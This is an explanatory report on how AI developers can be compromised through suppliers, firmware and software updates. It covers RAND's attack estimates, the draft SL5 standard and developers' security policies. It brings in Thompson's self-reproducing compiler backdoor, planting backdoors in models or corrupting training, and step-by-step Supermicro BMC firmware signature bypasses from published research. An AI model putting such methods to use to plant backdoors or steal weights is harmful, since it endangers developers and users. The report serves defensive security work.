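# Compromise of AI systems through suppliers, firmware and software updates

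## How suppliers come to have access to AI systems

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, which is any outside company whose hardware, software, hosting or staff an AI system depends on. An attacker who cannot break into an AI developer's own network may succeed against the maker of its servers, the publisher of a software library that its engineers install, or the firm that hosts its machines. Many suppliers have privileged access, which lets them read, change or control a system in ways an ordinary user cannot. They usually need this access for legitimate work, such as repairing servers, and the attacker aims to take it over.

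No AI developer builds its whole system alone. The chips alone involve many companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how states could check each other's AI work, lists NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies that would have to be free of suspicion before rivals could share a data centre. Developers also rely on cloud services, open-source libraries, datasets and models that someone else trained. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Melina Beykou (2026) compares shared code to a warehouse of standard bolts. If someone swaps the bolts for defective ones, every product built with them inherits the flaw. She adds that an organisation that buys an AI product can see little or nothing of what it is built on.

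### Model weights and where they sit

The AI model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers. In training, a program repeatedly feeds the model data from a very large collection, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The American research organisation RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of the leading models took up terabytes of storage and would keep growing.

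During training, the weights sit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. The accelerators are spread over many servers, and the training program saves copies of the weights to storage at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run. The finished model then goes to a model hub, the term used in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), Google's account of its own practice. The machines that answer users' requests download the model from the hub and load it into their own accelerators, a stage engineers call serving.

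Encryption can protect weights on a disk or a cable, but not inside the part of the chip that does the computing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI against the most capable states, states that sensitive data has to be unencrypted during computation. According to the standard, training, serving, fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) and research into a model's internals all need direct access to the weights. Even a careful developer therefore has readable weights on many machines, and each of those machines has suppliers.

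A thief wants a model's weights because stealing them avoids nearly the whole cost of making the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with a stolen copy needs only the computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture (how its calculations are arranged), which RAND thought a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. In 2024, running the model already cost only an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring and usage limits.

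*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer can centralise its model weights on secured servers, whereas research know-how is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Centralising the weights makes them easier to guard, but it also means that a supplier with deep access to those servers could reach the entire model.

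### Theft, alteration and disruption

Security engineers sort harms into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Thiergart and colleagues set out to protect all three. For an AI system, these losses mean stolen weights, altered training or model behaviour, and disrupted work. RAND's 2024 study covered only theft, so its findings about how attackers might steal weights do not necessarily apply to a saboteur who would rather alter them.

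An attacker can alter a model by poisoning its training data, editing the training code or changing the finished weights. One such alteration is a backdoor, which lets the model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Disruption can be as simple as a bad update that stops servers from starting.

Theft, alteration and disruption require different kinds of access. To steal files, an attacker needs a way into the system and a way to send out terabytes of data unnoticed. RAND counted the size of the files as an advantage for defenders for this reason. Alteration requires only a way in, and a few lines of code may be enough. Disruption also requires only a way in, but the victim notices it at once. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs.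 The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from both theft and sabotage as most important.

### Who the suppliers are

The table lists the layers of an AI data centre in order, from the hardware up to the people who look after it. Firmware, in the second row, is software that is stored in a hardware component and runs before or beneath the operating system.

| Supplier | What it can legitimately do | What an attacker in its place could do |
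|---|---|---|
| Chip and server maker | Design and assemble the hardware, install its identity keys, replace failed parts | Add a hidden function that leaks data, corrupts a model or plants a backdoor |
| Firmware maker | Write and sign the code that starts each component, including the BMC, a small separate computer that can control a server even when it is off | Turn off protections that higher layers rely on, survive a reinstallation of the operating system, stop servers from starting |
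| Data-centre or cloud operator | House, power, connect and restart machines; on rented machines, often run the software layer beneath the customer's own | Copy disks, reach the customer's machines from below, run unauthorised programs, cut off service |
| Open-source library | Publish new versions that customers' systems download, often automatically | Run code with the same rights as the program that loads the library: read weights or passwords, alter training |
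| Serving provider | Store a customer's model and run it on request | Copy the weights, swap in a changed model, read requests and answers |
| Outsourced support | Log in remotely or visit the site to diagnose and repair faults; reset accounts | Use the same logins to reach whatever the technician can reach |

Suppliers have these powers because of their position, but that doesn't show whether anyone has used them against an AI developer. How much an attacker gains also depends on how the customer uses the product. For example, an attacker would gain little by compromising a library that runs only on a test machine with no model weights on it.

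The hardware row is the hardest to judge. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists model corruption, backdoors and information extraction as possible effects of a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit hidden in an accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection, but few attackers have access to a chip factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats hardware backdoors as a serious concern when the adversary is a top-tier state, but not in most security situations.

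Suppliers have their own suppliers, and Thiergart and colleagues want developers to look into these fourth- and fifth-party companies, with which the developer has no contract. Software also has layers of dependencies. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that Log4j, a logging library in which researchers found a serious accidental flaw, sat as many as twelve layers down in some products.

### Three routes in

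The table covers three routes of access: code the supplier ships, credentials and support access it holds, and hardware or firmware it built.

Suppliers build, sign and publish software through an automated system called a release pipeline. An update channel then carries the new code to customers' machines, where it runs. Chaudhuri and colleagues identify the places where an intruder could insert something: the source code, the build system, the outside components used in the build, and the package repository from which customers download the result. Customers then install the altered software themselves, since standard security advice is to install updates promptly. This route attracts intruders because one successful change can reach thousands of customers. Models spread in much the same way. According to Beykou, Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted over 2.5 million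 public models in February 2026, and a developer who builds on one of them inherits whatever its maker put in.

An attacker with a supplier's credentials may not need malicious code. Passwords, access keys and remote-support accounts let the supplier's staff into a customer's systems, and a login with a stolen key looks much like a login by its owner. An intruder can get similar access through a hosting company, which controls its customers' machines from outside. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that in October 2026 an intruder reached development machines at Fireworks, a serving provider, through the cloud company that hosted them. This kind of access is usually narrower than the access a poisoned update gives, and the customer can revoke it once somebody notices the intrusion.

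An attacker who tampers with hardware or firmware works underneath the software that would normally look for intruders. Thiergart and colleagues explain that an accelerator's firmware is so sensitive because it implements the other security mechanisms. Whoever can modify it can disable the chip's memory isolation, its encrypted data paths, and its attestation (the signed report a chip gives of what it is running). Hardware and firmware tampering is also the slowest route to close. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, securing hardware supply chains would likely take years.

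In practice, these routes overlap. An attacker who steals a credential for a release pipeline can use it to ship code to customers. Firmware comes installed on the server's hardware, but later versions arrive through an update channel, like other software.

### What a signature proves

The standard protection for an update channel is code signing, which adds a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key released the code. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (2018), a bulletin from the American standards institute NIST, divides the work among a developer, a signer and a verifier.

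The developer writes, builds and tests the code, then submits it for signing. The signer, who may work for the same company, has a private key, which must stay secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. Often a certification authority has confirmed the signer's identity and issued a certificate tying the public key to it. The signer checks that the developer is authorised to request a signature. A program then reduces the file to a short fingerprint and uses the private key to compute a signature from it. On the customer's machine, the verifier, often part of the operating system, computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If one character of the code has changed since signing, the check fails and the machine can refuse to install the code. Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018), whose white paper the bulletin summarises, apply the method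 to firmware, operating systems, mobile apps and container images (software packaged ready to run).

A valid signature therefore shows that the code came from the holder of the key and has not been changed since it was signed, but not that the code is harmless. NIST's list of threats includes theft of the private key, which lets an attacker sign anything, and the signing of malicious code by the legitimate signer. The legitimate signer can do this unknowingly. If an intruder changes the code on the build server before it reaches the signer, the company signs the altered code and every customer's verifier accepts it.

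A provenance record, which is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a piece of software, partly closes this gap. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend it because it lets a customer check how a product was built as well as who released it. Code that entered outside the approved process should show up as a mismatch, but a malicious change that a trusted employee made in the approved source code would not.

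### One patch, followed to an isolated machine

Disconnecting the most valuable systems from the internet does not cut off their suppliers, because isolated machines still need the suppliers' patches. An isolated system has no direct connection to the internet, or only a few controlled ones. Isolation is fairly common in this industry. NVIDIA's *Overview and prerequisites* for Mission Control, the company's software for running AI clusters, recommends installation without internet access for most sites.

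Suppose NVIDIA fixes a fault in the software of its DGX servers, which are built for AI work. A programmer changes the source code, a build server turns it into an installable package, and the company signs the package and puts it in a public repository. Most DGX machines would then fetch the package over the network, which is the ordinary method according to NVIDIA's *Installing on “Air-Gapped” Systems*. For an isolated machine, an administrator copies the whole repository to a separate computer with internet access, which NVIDIA calls the "low-side" system. The copy can be as large as 250 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's *Installing Software on Air-Gapped DGX A100 Systems* suggests carrying it into the isolated area on portable USB drives or passing it through shared storage in a buffer network. The administrator then edits the server's list of update sources to point to the private copy, as NVIDIA's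 *Air-Gapped Installations* describes. The server checks the signature and installs the package with full administrator rights.

The server has never connected to the internet. Yet if an intruder had altered the code on the build server, the altered code would now be running inside the isolated area, because every later step copied it unchanged and the signature was genuine.

Isolation makes theft much harder, because the planted code cannot easily contact the attacker for instructions and has no obvious way to send out terabytes of weights. The delay in installing a patch on an isolated system also gives the customer time to test it, or to hear that other customers have found a problem with it. Isolation protects less against alteration and disruption, since code that corrupts a training run or shuts down servers needs no outside connection once it is in place.

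Isolation also has drawbacks, and it isn't practical for every system. RAND noted that developers who sell access to a model must keep it available online, which limits how far they can isolate it. Thiergart and colleagues propose doing all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection, but even that network must take in data, code and firmware. Under their proposal, outside data is held in a separate staging area for screening, and code that runs next to the weights must pass tests and be signed. The accelerators accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which stops most forgers but leaves the developer dependent on the manufacturer's key.

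Vendors' parts and technicians also have to enter the protected zone, because accelerators fail and need replacing. Under the draft standard, a vendor's technician may enter only with a continuous escort from the most thoroughly vetted class of staff, who log everything the technician does. The escort can see which board the technician installs, but not what firmware is on it.

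## What threat analysis says about suppliers

The problem of a part that looks right but may carry hidden code is older than AI data centres. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave the best-known account of it in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". He showed that a programmer can read every line of a program's source code, find nothing wrong, compile it personally and still end up running a backdoor. His argument follows from how people build software and doesn't depend on any incident.

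### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A compiler translates source code, which people write and read, into machine code, which a processor runs. The compiler is itself a program with its own source code. Thompson's attack exploits the fact that a compiler's makers usually compile each new version with the previous one.

1. The attacker adds some lines to the compiler's source code. With these lines, the compiler recognises the program that checks passwords at login and, while translating it, slips in a second password that always works.
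2. The attacker adds further lines that recognise the source code of the compiler itself. Whenever the compiler translates a new copy of itself, it inserts both sets of lines into the result.
3. The attacker compiles the altered source code with an honest compiler and installs the result as the system's official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes all the added lines from the source code, which is now clean.
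5. The next person to compile the clean source code has to use the installed compiler. It recognises its own source code and puts both alterations back into the new copy.

Inspecting the source code of the login program or the compiler reveals nothing, and recompiling everything from clean source code reinserts the backdoor. Code signing and provenance records don't catch it either, because they accurately show that the right company signed software built from the right source code with the approved compiler. Thompson added that an attacker could use the same method in lower layers, down to a processor's microcode, and that the backdoor becomes harder to detect the lower it sits. The attack can fail if either program is thoroughly rewritten, because the corrupted compiler may no longer recognise it as a target.

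David A. Wheeler, an American computer scientist, described a test for Thompson's backdoor in a 2005 paper and a 2009 doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The test starts with a suspect compiler, A, and its published source code, S. The tester compiles S with another compiler, T, written by someone else. The result, B, has different machine code from A because T translates code differently, but B should do the same job as A because both come from S. The tester then compiles S again with B, which produces C. If A has no backdoor and was made by compiling S with itself, C should match A bit for bit, because two programs that do the same job have compiled the same source code. If A contains the backdoor, C will differ from A, because A was not used to make C.

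Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is large and widely used in industry, and a small one that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier work. T may have faults, and even backdoors, but the test assumes that none of them affects this compilation in the same way as A's. It also assumes that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input. The tester needs the source code and a trustworthy machine on which to run the comparison. Even then, a match shows only that A corresponds to S, so somebody still has to read S.

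These conditions are easier to meet for ordinary software than for AI accelerators. C has several independent compilers, but code for an NVIDIA accelerator normally passes through NVIDIA's closed tools at the last step. A customer who has neither the source code of those tools nor an independent alternative to them can't run Wheeler's test.

### RAND's estimates of who could do it

Thompson showed what a supplier, or someone who has corrupted one, could do. Estimates of how many attackers could do something similar have so far rested mostly on expert judgement. RAND (2024) listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, which it calls attack vectors. It included a vector if any of three conditions was met: there was evidence that somebody had carried it out, most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or several experts testified to cases that were not public.

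Three of the vectors form the category of supply chain attacks. The broadest covers the services and equipment an organisation uses, from GPUs and operating systems to chat software, printers and building wiring. Another covers outside code that developers build into their own. The last covers vendors with access to information, such as a code-hosting site or a consultant who helps configure servers. As an example of the last, RAND cites the theft of tens of millions of security-clearance records from the US government's personnel office. The intruders got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor.

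Suppliers also appear elsewhere on the list. A separate AI-specific vector covers deliberate compromise of machine-learning software. Under physical access, RAND points out that an attacker can use a cleaning or maintenance firm just as effectively as a computer company if the firm's staff can enter the right room. It also describes an investor who presses a developer to work with another institution and use that institution's software. A supplier may also be complicit. Governments may oblige a company to cooperate by law or by secret agreement, and for decades the CIA and German intelligence covertly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that many governments bought.

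RAND sorted attackers into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level for each. The table gives RAND's estimates for the supplier routes, with its scores of 1 to 5 converted to the percentages they stand for.

| Attacker | Rough size of one operation | Success through services, equipment or outside code | Success through a vendor with access to information | Level meant to stop it |
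|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One person, weeks, $10,000 | 20–40% | Up to 20% | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million (an insider has less money but more access) | 60–80% | 20–40% | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Over 80% | 40–60% | SL4 |
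| OC5, top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | Over 80% | 60–80% | SL5 |

Compromised machine-learning software has the same scores as services, equipment and outside code. On these estimates, a capable criminal group could attack through a supplier without a state's resources. According to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

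The percentages are for a single operation by the most capable attacker in each group against an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. A score of 60–80% for crime syndicates therefore doesn't mean that a gang would probably steal a leading developer's weights through a supplier.

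RAND based its scores on interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion gives 31), including government security specialists, security staff at leading AI companies and people who study insider threats. The experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and debated them in workshops, though most gave feedback on fewer than half of the attack vectors. The published scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion, and RAND overruled an expert only where known cases contradicted the claim. Opinions varied far more on supply chain attacks than on ordinary hacking, and the experts agreed less about state attackers than about weaker ones. The estimates for state attacks through the supply chain, which matter most to a leading developer, are therefore the least certain in the table.

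The scores could be wrong in either direction. RAND thought it plausible that they were underestimates, because many of its national-security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that has already built its tools can also reuse them at little expense. However, a developer with much better protection than the average technology company should do better than the scores suggest, but the scores don't show how much better.

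### What the higher levels ask of suppliers

RAND used a rule of thumb to turn the estimates into requirements, which the experts then adjusted. A defence against a given attack is first required at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. SL1 and SL2 include few supplier requirements beyond checking the reputation of important software and reviewing vendors' security.

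At SL3, the developer keeps an inventory of its software, chooses hardware with security in mind, and holds suppliers to a standard consistent with its own. RAND extends this to the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. Thieves once reached the payment data of the American retailer Target through its heating and cooling system. Under SL3, weights held by a cloud company should be on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other organisation uses. Code that accesses the weights should contain as little outside software as possible, all of it well established.

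SL4 is meant to withstand most state operations. Only approved programs may run, and all software must meet level 3 of SLSA, an industry framework for build security. That level requires a hardened build system and provenance records that are difficult to forge. The source code of hardware must be audited. At SL5, the developer either makes its own software and hardware or buys them from an extremely reliable source, and it uses mathematical proof to verify key hardware components. SL3, SL4 and SL5 require two, four and eight independent layers of security respectively, so that one compromised product does not expose the weights.

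Thompson's argument still partly applies when a developer makes things in-house, since its engineers will still use other people's compilers and chips. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

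RAND's later study of algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better models, changes which suppliers matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels that supplement protection of the weights. They note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months. A thief who copied such improvements could save years of work without stealing the weights.

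Because this know-how is scattered, the maker of a developer's chat software may hold valuable secrets even if it has no contact with a training cluster. Supply-chain assurance first appears at level 3 of the insight scale. At the top two levels, the developer also divides up its supply chain, in line with the study's general advice to limit how much any one person or system knows. The experts behind this study were especially worried about people, and rated recruiting staff, exploiting weak personnel procedures and taking advantage of careless talk as highly feasible even for amateurs. Better control of suppliers would not prevent most of these attacks.

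### Work on an SL5 standard

Several groups have since tried to turn the definition of SL5 into something a developer could build. The main effort is the SL5 Task Force, set up in March 2025. That May, its co-lead Thiergart (2025) described it in the conference talk *Security* as a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists more than 50 participants, including chip providers and data-centre operators. By the time of the draft standard in March 2026, the technical side alone had about 100 members, and the target was 2028 or 2029, when a developer that had prepared properly should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

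Thiergart and colleagues begin with the measures that take years to arrange, many of which involve suppliers. Chip makers must design security features into an accelerator before finalising the silicon, so a developer that wants them must ask years before delivery. The draft also requires developers to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, to write their security requirements into subcontractors' contracts, and to vet outside engineers who work on critical components. Where no supplier is safe enough, the developer should build the part itself and keep the source code and build scripts needed to maintain it.

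The draft often calls for a second supplier as protection against a corrupted one. For instance, traffic between two sites must pass through two encryption devices in a row from different makers, a practice taken from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". The reasoning, similar to Wheeler's, is that an attacker who has corrupted one product is unlikely to have corrupted an unrelated one in the same way. With accelerators, where this approach is harder to follow, the draft calls for diverse suppliers only where feasible and allows developers to substitute other precautions where the market offers little choice.

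Developers must also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host computer cannot read the accelerator's protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would find a feature that doesn't work, but they might miss an extra circuit that stays inactive until it receives a signal. Sampling is also likely to miss an attack that alters only a few boards. In a hypothetical delivery of 10,000 boards, 5 of them altered, a developer who tests 100 has about a 5% chance of including an altered board in the sample.

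The draft refers readers to existing NIST guidance for most of its hardware supply-chain controls, so it adds fewer new ideas there than it does on networks or chips. It is a first version, and its authors expect to revise it heavily. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach that level. NIST has also published a draft, SP 800-239, which analyses threats and gaps in AI data centres. The NIST draft is voluntary, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's note, warns that earlier NIST publications have often become part of what regulators expect.

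### Many suppliers, and what they share

Even good suppliers add up to a considerable risk if there are enough of them. Let p be the chance that an attacker compromises a given supplier within a year, and n the number of suppliers. Each supplier escapes with probability 1 − p. If their fates are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is compromised is

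1 − (1 − p)^n.

In a hypothetical example with 50 suppliers, each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 10 suppliers it would be about 10%, and with 200 about 87%. Dropping half of the 50 suppliers or halving the risk at each would lower the chance from 39% to about 22%.

The formula gives the chance that some supplier is compromised, which is very different from the chance that someone steals the weights. Many suppliers have no route to the weights, and an intruder at one that does may not notice the route or may fail at the next step. RAND's percentages can't be used as p, because they estimate how likely an operation is to succeed once an attacker has decided to try, while p also depends on how often anyone tries. For example, if each attempt has a 30% chance of success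 (another invented figure, in the middle of RAND's band for professional opportunists), five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that suppliers are independent. Suppliers run the same operating systems, buy from the same chip makers and build the same open-source libraries into their products. One such library is LiteLLM, which many AI products use to call models and which attackers poisoned. Hardware has common sources too. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, which creates a lasting opening for supply chain attacks. It recommends that governments map these dependencies before moving production elsewhere.

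If the 50 suppliers all use the same library, each one's 1% annual risk might consist of 0.5% from its own weaknesses and 0.5% from the library. The chance that at least one supplier is compromised in a year would then fall from 39% to about 23%, because a compromise of the library affects all the suppliers in the same year instead of different suppliers in different years. But there would also be a 0.5% chance that all 50 are compromised together, which was practically impossible when their risks were independent.

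Shared code most weakens defences that rely on a second supplier. Suppose a developer sends its traffic through two encryption devices from two of these companies, so that a spy must corrupt both. If the companies were independent, the chance of both being compromised in a year would be 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. With the shared library it is about 1 in 200, fifty times higher. Eight layers of security have the same weakness if several of them run the same code, and so does Wheeler's test if the two compilers share an ancestor.

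A list of direct suppliers won't reveal that they share a component, because the component usually sits a few layers down. A developer can shorten its list of suppliers and still have a serious problem if those that remain all depend on one library. Thiergart and colleagues add a further kind of dependence, in which one attacker poisons both a developer's software and its training data so that each attack makes the other more harmful.

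### Which attackers developers promise to stop

AI developers have published policies for protecting their most capable models. RAND observed that these policies often define a level of protection by the attackers it should withstand, so the attackers they exclude matter as much as the measures they list. In 2024, RAND found that none of the policies yet contained concrete plans for security measures.

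The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used RAND's scale to recommend SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The choice of level makes a large difference for suppliers, because SL2 calls for a review of vendors' security, while detailed demands on hardware and build systems come only at SL3 and SL4.

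Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced, the ASL-3 standard was meant to protect model weights against criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and most insiders. It did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, for example by devising new methods of attack or recruiting an insider. Anthropic reasoned that models at this level should not add much to what such states could already do. The exclusion would probably have applied to a state that recruited a technician at a cloud company or corrupted a server maker to reach Anthropic, but not to a criminal group that used a poisoned software library.

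The May 2025 version also removed what Anthropic called "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the term included any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and that outsiders could not tell how many employees had such access. Anthropic described the change as minor and said it would strengthen its protection against insiders as it prepared for its next level, ASL-4.

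In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies whose machines hold them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and in his view that had to include a team working inside Amazon, Google or Microsoft, with control of the buildings and the hardware. He thought Anthropic was unlikely to be able to stop such a team and was therefore probably breaking its own policy. Jason Clinton, one of Anthropic's security chiefs, replied that the company applied the ASL-3 protections everywhere without exception, including in its cloud environments, but that he could not discuss particular partners.

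Habryka argues persuasively that Anthropic depends on its hosts, since the owner of a machine has powers over it that a tenant's policies cannot remove. But whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on what the hosts have agreed to and how well anyone checks that they comply, and those arrangements are confidential.

Hardware makers also exclude some attackers. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the commercial threat models for the security features of AI accelerators leave out physical attacks. If a developer excludes targeted state operations and its chip maker excludes physical tampering, neither company has committed to defending against a state agent who opens up a server.

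## Laboratory attacks on server firmware

An attacker can sometimes get beneath a server's operating system without opening the machine, because the BMC offers much of the same access over a network. The evidence for this route is more direct than RAND's, which relied on experts' views of what attackers could do. Since 2023, several teams of researchers have broken into the firmware of commercial servers and published their methods.

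### How a BMC works

A BMC lets technicians manage a server remotely, even when the server has crashed. In his August 2026 conference talk *Lights Out*, HD Moore describes it as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, storage, copy of Linux and list of users. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the server's main processors and keeps running after they shut down, stopping only when the mains power is cut. Some BMCs have their own network port, while others share the server's and so are no better protected from the network than the server is.

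A technician who logs in to the BMC can remotely see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, switch it on and off, and install new firmware. They can also attach a disk image as if it were a USB drive and start the server from it. An intruder with the same login could start the server from their own operating system and read any unencrypted disk.

The BMC also has hardware links to the host, the main server it manages. Moore describes a BMC from the server maker HPE that can read and write a 16-megabyte window of the host's memory without the host's operating system detecting it. In 2019, researchers used this link to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. Dell's BMCs supply small virtual disks containing programs that the host runs before its operating system loads.

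An attacker can also use the host to take control of the BMC. On some products, anyone with full control of the host's operating system can add a BMC user or install BMC firmware without a BMC password, because the internal channel between the host and the BMC doesn't require one. When companies rent out whole servers, one tenant could leave such a user or firmware in place for the next. Moore notes that providers of such servers disable the channel.

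Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the host's disk doesn't remove an implant in the BMC, which keeps its software, settings and accounts on a separate flash chip. Installing fresh BMC firmware may not remove it either, because the software already running on the BMC carries out the update and reports the result. An implant can therefore fake the update, as one found on HPE servers in 2021 did. To be certain of removing an implant, a technician has to rewrite the chip directly with a hardware programmer.

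### Why Supermicro's BMCs accepted altered firmware

Supermicro, a large American server maker, signs its BMC firmware, and the BMC is supposed to check the signature and refuse altered images. In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed that Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research Team had found a way around this check, a flaw listed as CVE-2024-10237. The firmware security company Binarly then analyzed the flaw in detail in *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025).

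A firmware image is one large file with several parts, including a bootloader that starts the BMC, a kernel (the core of its operating system) and a file system. The signature doesn't cover every part, because some areas hold settings that change in use. The image therefore contains a table that lists each part, where it begins, how long it is and whether it is signed. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, sets out the three steps of the check:

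1. The BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the new image.
2. It reads the table in the new image, joins all the signed parts end to end, and computes a fingerprint of the result.
3. It uses the public key to check that fingerprint against the signature. If they agree, it installs the image.

The weakness is in step 2, because the BMC reads the table from the same image it is checking. In a simplified example, an image has three signed parts, A, B and C. The attacker copies B into an empty area of the image, puts malicious code X where B used to be, and edits the table to give B's new position. The BMC follows the table, joins A, B and C, gets the right fingerprint and accepts the image. When it next starts, it runs the code in B's usual place, which is now X.

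Signing the table should have prevented this, but the BMC used the first table it found in the file. An attacker could put an altered table ahead of the genuine one, and the BMC would follow the altered table while including the genuine one in the fingerprint as ordinary data. The attacker did not need to break the cryptography or steal Supermicro's key.

Binarly tested the attack on one board's firmware in an emulator, a program that imitates the BMC's hardware, and got its own code to run at startup. The company also scanned its collection of firmware images and found hundreds of Supermicro products with this flaw or one of two related ones.

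Supermicro's first fix allowed only approved positions in the table and restricted which parts could count as signed, but the BMC still used the first table it found. Ivanov, who works at Binarly, bypassed the fix (CVE-2025-7937) with a table containing a single entry. The entry had an approved name and position and covered all the genuine signed content as one block. The fingerprint was correct again, and the location where the real bootloader starts was free for other code.

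Binarly also tested a board that Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust, a component, usually in hardware, that all later checks rely on. On this board the table had a fixed position and the signature check ran in a protected environment separate from the BMC's operating system, but the table still came from the uploaded image. The researchers replaced 512 bytes of the kernel, kept the original bytes in an unused area, and edited the table so that the BMC computed the fingerprint from the original kernel (CVE-2025-6198). The root of trust should then have stopped the altered kernel at startup, but it checked only the bootloader. Binarly confirmed on the physical board that the altered kernel ran.

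The second round of fixes also failed. Supermicro now required the table to be in its proper place and a listed part of the image to cover that place. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that a listed part one byte long satisfied this rule. On one board, the update also removed the restrictions added by the first fix. Supermicro's third set of fixes, in January 2026, made the fingerprint cover the whole table that the BMC actually uses, so any change to the table changes the fingerprint.

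Ivanov considers the flaw closed after more than a year, but has two reservations. Supermicro has kept the same signing keys, and on the board with the root of trust, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already has full control could switch it off.

Supermicro rated the two 2025 flaws at 7.2 out of 10 because the attacker needs administrator rights first, and it knew of no malicious use. An attacker with those rights already controls the BMC, and the forged image makes that control permanent. But Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* points out that an attacker could instead trick an administrator into installing the image. A corrupt reseller or repair firm could also get it onto a server. The BMC would accept the file as Supermicro's own, even though the attacker had no access to Supermicro's release pipeline. Binarly recommends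 comparing the file with a fingerprint on Supermicro's website, which would catch the forgery unless the attacker controlled the website too.

### One firmware supplier behind many servers

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware, MegaRAC, from American Megatrends (AMI). SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists Asrock, Asus, Arm, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Inspur, Lenovo, NVIDIA and Qualcomm among the companies whose devices contain AMI's BMC firmware, and puts the number of such devices in the millions. A developer that buys servers from two of these companies to reduce risk may therefore be running the same AMI code on both.

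NVIDIA's security team studied the MegaRAC firmware while examining one of the company's own products. The team had no source code and reverse-engineered a firmware image. According to the summary of its DEF CON talk, *Breaking BMC* (2023), it found several flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports a total of 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits.

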